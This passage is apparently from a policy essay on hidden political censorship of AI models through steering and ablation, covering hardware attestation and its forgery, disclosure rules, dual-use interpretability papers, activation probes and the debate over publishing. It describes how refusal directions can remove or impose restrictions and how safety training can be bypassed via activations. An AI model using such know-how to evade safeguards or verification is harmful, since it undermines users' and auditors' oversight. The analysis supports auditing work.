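Attested hardware could address this. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer computes a hash of the software and weights a server has loaded, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of them changes. The chip signs the hash, and a user's app verifies the signature and compares the hash with a published value before sending a question. Apple has used a similar system for its cloud AI service since 2024.

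The hash would have to cover the complete software, because a steering vector is only a few thousand numbers and applying it takes a line or two of code. If the hash covered only the weights, the Dutch company would pass. Someone would also have to read the software and confirm that it contained no steering. The EU code's *Model Documentation Form* requires much less. According to the wording on Dastra, a developer that distributes files can prove a model's authenticity with a hash, while one that runs a service can use a web address, which doesn't show what software the service is running.

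Attestation slowed most typical queries by less than 7% in 2024 benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The company would also have to publish a new hash for every update, which would slow urgent fixes. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations, including for Nvidia's chips, with equipment costing less than $1,000. This is a more serious weakness because the company being checked usually has that access or rents the server from someone who does. Attestation would catch an unauthorized change like those xAI reported, but it might not catch a company willing to tamper with its machines, so random comparisons would still be useful as a second check.

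Neither method detects anything that a developer trained into the published weights. Passing both would show that the assistant was the published model, but that model could still withhold information.

### Objections to disclosure

Publishing a list of the broad categories of dangerous subjects a model restricts is unlikely to give much help to people who want to misuse it, because OpenAI's published rules already name subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and anyone who asks a model for such help will see it refuse. Details of how the restriction works are more sensitive, so a company could publish that it blocks help with making a bomb but allows general facts about explosives, and give the filter's threshold and test prompts only to an auditor.

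Private individuals are a harder case. Someone who gets a company to stop repeating a false accusation wouldn't want their name on a public list next to it. The company could report the number and type of such requests without the names.

Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. The AI Act already protects trade secrets when developers share documentation, and authorities must keep what they receive confidential. The Dutch company could keep the vector secret and still report that it steers answers about the strike. The subject, the date and the embassy's request have nothing to do with its technology. Confidential reporting would protect more of its secrets, but students using the assistant still wouldn't know that its answers left out the deaths.

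The hardest objection to answer is that a government may forbid a company to reveal a censorship demand. A company with staff in that country could be punished there for obeying another country's disclosure rule. It could apply the restriction only to users in that country, as social media companies sometimes do, and answer fully everywhere else. The rule could also let the company write "the law forbids an answer" in place of who requested the restriction, though for many subjects readers would guess the government anyway. Even if a secrecy order hides the request and its date, testers in other countries can still measure the effect, provided they think to ask about the censored subject.

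## Who gains from interpretability research

The Dutch company in the homework example could have learned to steer its assistant from published papers, most of which researchers wrote to understand models or to remove restrictions from them. Researchers call such work dual-use because people can turn it to good or harmful ends. An argument for keeping it private would need four premises:

1. The methods that remove a restriction can also impose one.
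2. Censors would use them.
3. They would give censors something that training and filters don't.
4. The harm would outweigh the benefit to auditors and users.

### What researchers say about their own methods

Cyberey and Evans accept that the methods work both ways, as their experiments showed. They write that their technique could help a dissident read censored material or a criminal get a model to write phishing emails. They still believe that publishing it does more good than harm, partly because otherwise only companies and governments would have the knowledge, and they might misuse it.

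García-Ferrero and colleagues present induced refusal as a useful form of moderation for operators who want a model to avoid political topics and answer everything else. A bank might reasonably want that for its customer service. But their ethics statement says that they "exclusively disable refusal behaviour for political topics", which doesn't fit the experiment in which they made a model refuse questions about the NHS and the EU.

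They also say that they add no fundamentally new knowledge for creating dangerous models, since methods for removing safety restrictions and models without those restrictions were already public. This is a fair answer to someone worried that models will give out bomb recipes, but it doesn't address the worry that an operator could use their method to suppress political discussion.

Other papers have a similar gap. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers models away from toxic text, acknowledges that the same method could make them more toxic. It adds that every steering method has this problem, and that its own doesn't enable new attacks on services that keep their models' internals private, because it requires access to those internals. *Selective Steering* (2026) likewise says that the need for access limits misuse. Both points make sense if the danger is an outsider attacking someone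 else's service, but a censor is more likely to run the service or have influence over the company that does.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) lists content moderation among the legitimate uses of steering, but warns that someone with access to a model's internals could make its output biased or deceptive while keeping it fluent, "in ways simple prompting cannot".

Goyal and Daumé planned to share the code needed to repeat their experiments but withhold the exact settings that could weaken the safeguards of models in use. Withholding the settings slows down careless imitators, but anyone with the code and a model's weights could probably work out similar settings. It also guards only against people who want to remove restrictions.

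### Whether anyone uses them for political censorship

There seems to be no public report of a company or government using steering or ablation to suppress a political subject. The documented cases of such suppression involve training, instructions and classifiers.

Baptista reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Huawei and Zhejiang University had retrained DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 of Huawei's chips. Huawei described the new model as "nearly 100% successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset with 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts instructing language models to sort such material into 38 categories, including culture and sports as well as controversial political subjects. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) includes one prompt for writing provocative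 questions about China and another instructing a model to answer them in line with "core socialist values", correct obvious violations and avoid traps.

The lack of reports about steering is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because a company could steer a model on its own servers without outsiders knowing. Chinese patents or companies' internal documents might describe such a system even if research papers don't.

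At least one company subject to China's rules has the necessary tools. In *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released sparse autoencoders for seven of its models so that others could find and steer the models' features. In one example, a model answering in English began to mix in Chinese. The team found a feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English. The team also used features for other nonpolitical tasks: detecting toxic text, changing a story's style and reducing endless repetition.

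One of the team's methods could matter a good deal for censorship, because it makes the suppression permanent. During fine-tuning, the team added a penalty whenever an unwanted feature was more active than usual:

penalty = max(0, f − a)

Here f is the feature's activity before the autoencoder discards weak features, and a is its average activity on ordinary text in the same language. If a is 0.5, an activity of 2 adds a penalty of 1.5, while an activity of 0.3 adds nothing. Training gradually lowers the feature's activity, so no one has to steer the model afterwards.

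With the larger of two training sets, this reduced the share of answers that unexpectedly contained Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in one with 8 billion. If a company could do the same with a feature for a political subject, the restriction would be in the weights of every copy of the model.

The team's work on repetition suggests why this could be difficult. The features active when a model got stuck in a loop were also active when a user asked it to repeat something, so the team didn't train the model to suppress them. A feature for the 1989 crackdown might similarly be active during permitted questions about Beijing in the 1980s.

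Alibaba's terms for the toolkit also prohibit using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" for anything other than scientific research, or to produce and spread harmful information that violates "socialist core values". Read broadly, the terms could forbid a newspaper from using Alibaba's tools to remove political censorship from Qwen, though they don't clearly stop Alibaba from using the tools to add censorship.

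### What the methods would add

If Huawei's figure is right and also holds for disguised questions, training already achieves most of what a censor wants from refusals. Steering would mainly save money and time. Huawei used 1,000 chips for retraining, whereas finding a refusal direction takes a few hundred prompts and can be done in hours. These savings matter most to organizations with small budgets, such as a company that hosts someone else's model.

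Steering is less promising for controlling what a model says instead of the facts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes it as powerful for changing mood but "an unreliable mechanism for factual or identity-based constraints".

Reading a model's internals to detect a subject is more developed than changing them, but early results were poor. For *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small Llama model and found 134 features with a recognizable meaning. Their best rule blocked a prompt if at least eight of these features were strongly active on the same token. They tested it on 250 harmful prompts, which they had rewritten as indirect questions, and 250 harmless ones.

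| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard, an ordinary filter | 39.2% | 0% |
| Best rule using internal features | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as the ordinary filter, but it would be useless in a public service. If one prompt in a thousand were forbidden, it would block about 270 harmless prompts for each forbidden one it caught.

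Large laboratories have since made detection much more practical. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini. The best ones were about as accurate as a language model reading the same prompts, at less than a 10,000th of the cost. The researchers also tried using the probe's result only when its score was below one threshold or above another, and sending the uncertain cases in between to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a 50th of the cost.

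*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a much larger model, with about 501 billion parameters. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and checks every token. With 64 people using the model at once, running the probe on one extra chip reduced the system's text output by only 0.6%.

A censor could train the same kind of probe on political subjects. The probe would need many labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million, but language models wrote all the labels. The leaked Chinese dataset shows that someone has already written instructions for labelling political content. The probes for Gemini did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts, but a political censor doesn't need to stop determined people.

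A probe could also make censorship narrower. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested often refused both criticism and attempts to organize people, but could distinguish between them, so a company could train a probe to block only the organizing. The company could also do this without the model's internals by having a second language model classify each request, but a probe would cost less.

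### Who can get inside a model

Publication gives everyone the same instructions, but not everyone can follow them. The table shows who has the necessary access.

| Who | Can read or edit the internals | Can change what the service's users see |
|---|---|---|
| A company running its own closed model | Yes | Yes |
| A company hosting an open-weight model | Yes | Yes |
| A company using another's API | No | Yes, with prompts and filters |
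| An auditor of an open-weight model | Yes, in a downloaded copy | No |
| An auditor of a closed model | Only with permission | No |
| A user of the app | No | No |

Whoever runs a model can steer it without anyone's permission. An outside auditor needs either published weights or the company's consent, and a company with something to hide can refuse. A censor can therefore use a new steering method on every model it runs, while outside auditors can use a new inspection method only on the models they can access.

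Auditors also have a harder job than censors, because they have to persuade other people that a finding is correct, whereas a censor only has to check that the edited model no longer gives the facts. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that the field has no standard way to check its experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them because their methods differed. A company accused of suppressing a subject could exploit such disagreements.

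Keeping the methods secret wouldn't remove this advantage. Many of their developers work for companies that run models, including Alibaba, Google and Anthropic. If these companies stopped publishing, they would still know how to steer their models, but auditors would know less about what to look for. Secrecy would mainly hold back organizations that can run a model but have no research team, like the Dutch company. Even they would be held back little from using the simplest methods, because deriving a direction takes little more than averaging and subtraction.

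Who gains also depends on whether the models people use have published weights. Outsiders can examine the internals of Chinese models such as Qwen because their developers publish the weights, which is how Casademunt and colleagues recovered withheld facts from them. If the developers stopped publishing weights, auditors would lose most of the benefit of interpretability, while censors could still use it as before.

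On the public record, auditors and users have gained more than censors. Researchers have recovered facts, found features that control political answers and released models with fewer restrictions, while there is no known case of political censorship by steering. But the record is biased, because auditors publish their successes and censors have good reason not to. It also includes a harm other than censorship. *What Can We Actually Steer?* points out that anyone with access to a model's activations can bypass its safety training with simple arithmetic.

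### The debate about publishing

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether to publish interpretability research at all. They worried that it might help companies build more powerful models before anyone knew how to make them safe. The post that started the discussion recommended showing potentially risky results to a small number of trusted people first.

One participant in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued for restraint because understanding a model and improving it are "all one tech tree". The participant compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for building reactors and a part for bombs, and expected that researchers would often learn only years later how a result could be used.

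Other participants favoured openness. One argued that far more people work on making AI powerful than on understanding it, so a published result makes a bigger difference to the people trying to understand it. Another quoted the argument that software tools become good when thousands of people use them and contribute small improvements. The person who made that argument would accept powerful AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

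Later evidence on whether interpretability makes AI more powerful is mixed. A respondent to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* acknowledges that some developers have credited interpretability for improvements, but knows of none that lasted as models grew. The respondent adds that this doesn't justify publishing everything, since a single exception could have a very large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, argues that studies of how models direct their attention have led to many fundamental improvements. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because the Stanford post's definition of interpretability also includes informal analysis that draws on intuition.

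The argument for restraint applies more directly to censorship than to powerful AI. Turning an insight about a model into a better model takes a lot of further work, but anyone with a refusal direction can impose a restriction by reversing its sign. Researchers therefore can't publish what helps auditors without also helping censors. The argument about tools is weaker for censorship, because an easy-to-use, well-tested steering library would also help a small company that wanted to censor.

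Steering and ablation are already public, so it is too late to withhold them. Withholding could still matter for a method that nobody has demonstrated, such as one that reliably removes a single event from a model's answers without changing anything else. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and publish once the maker has fixed it. But the company that runs a model may exploit a censorship method itself, so researchers would do better to tell auditors first and give them time to develop a test.
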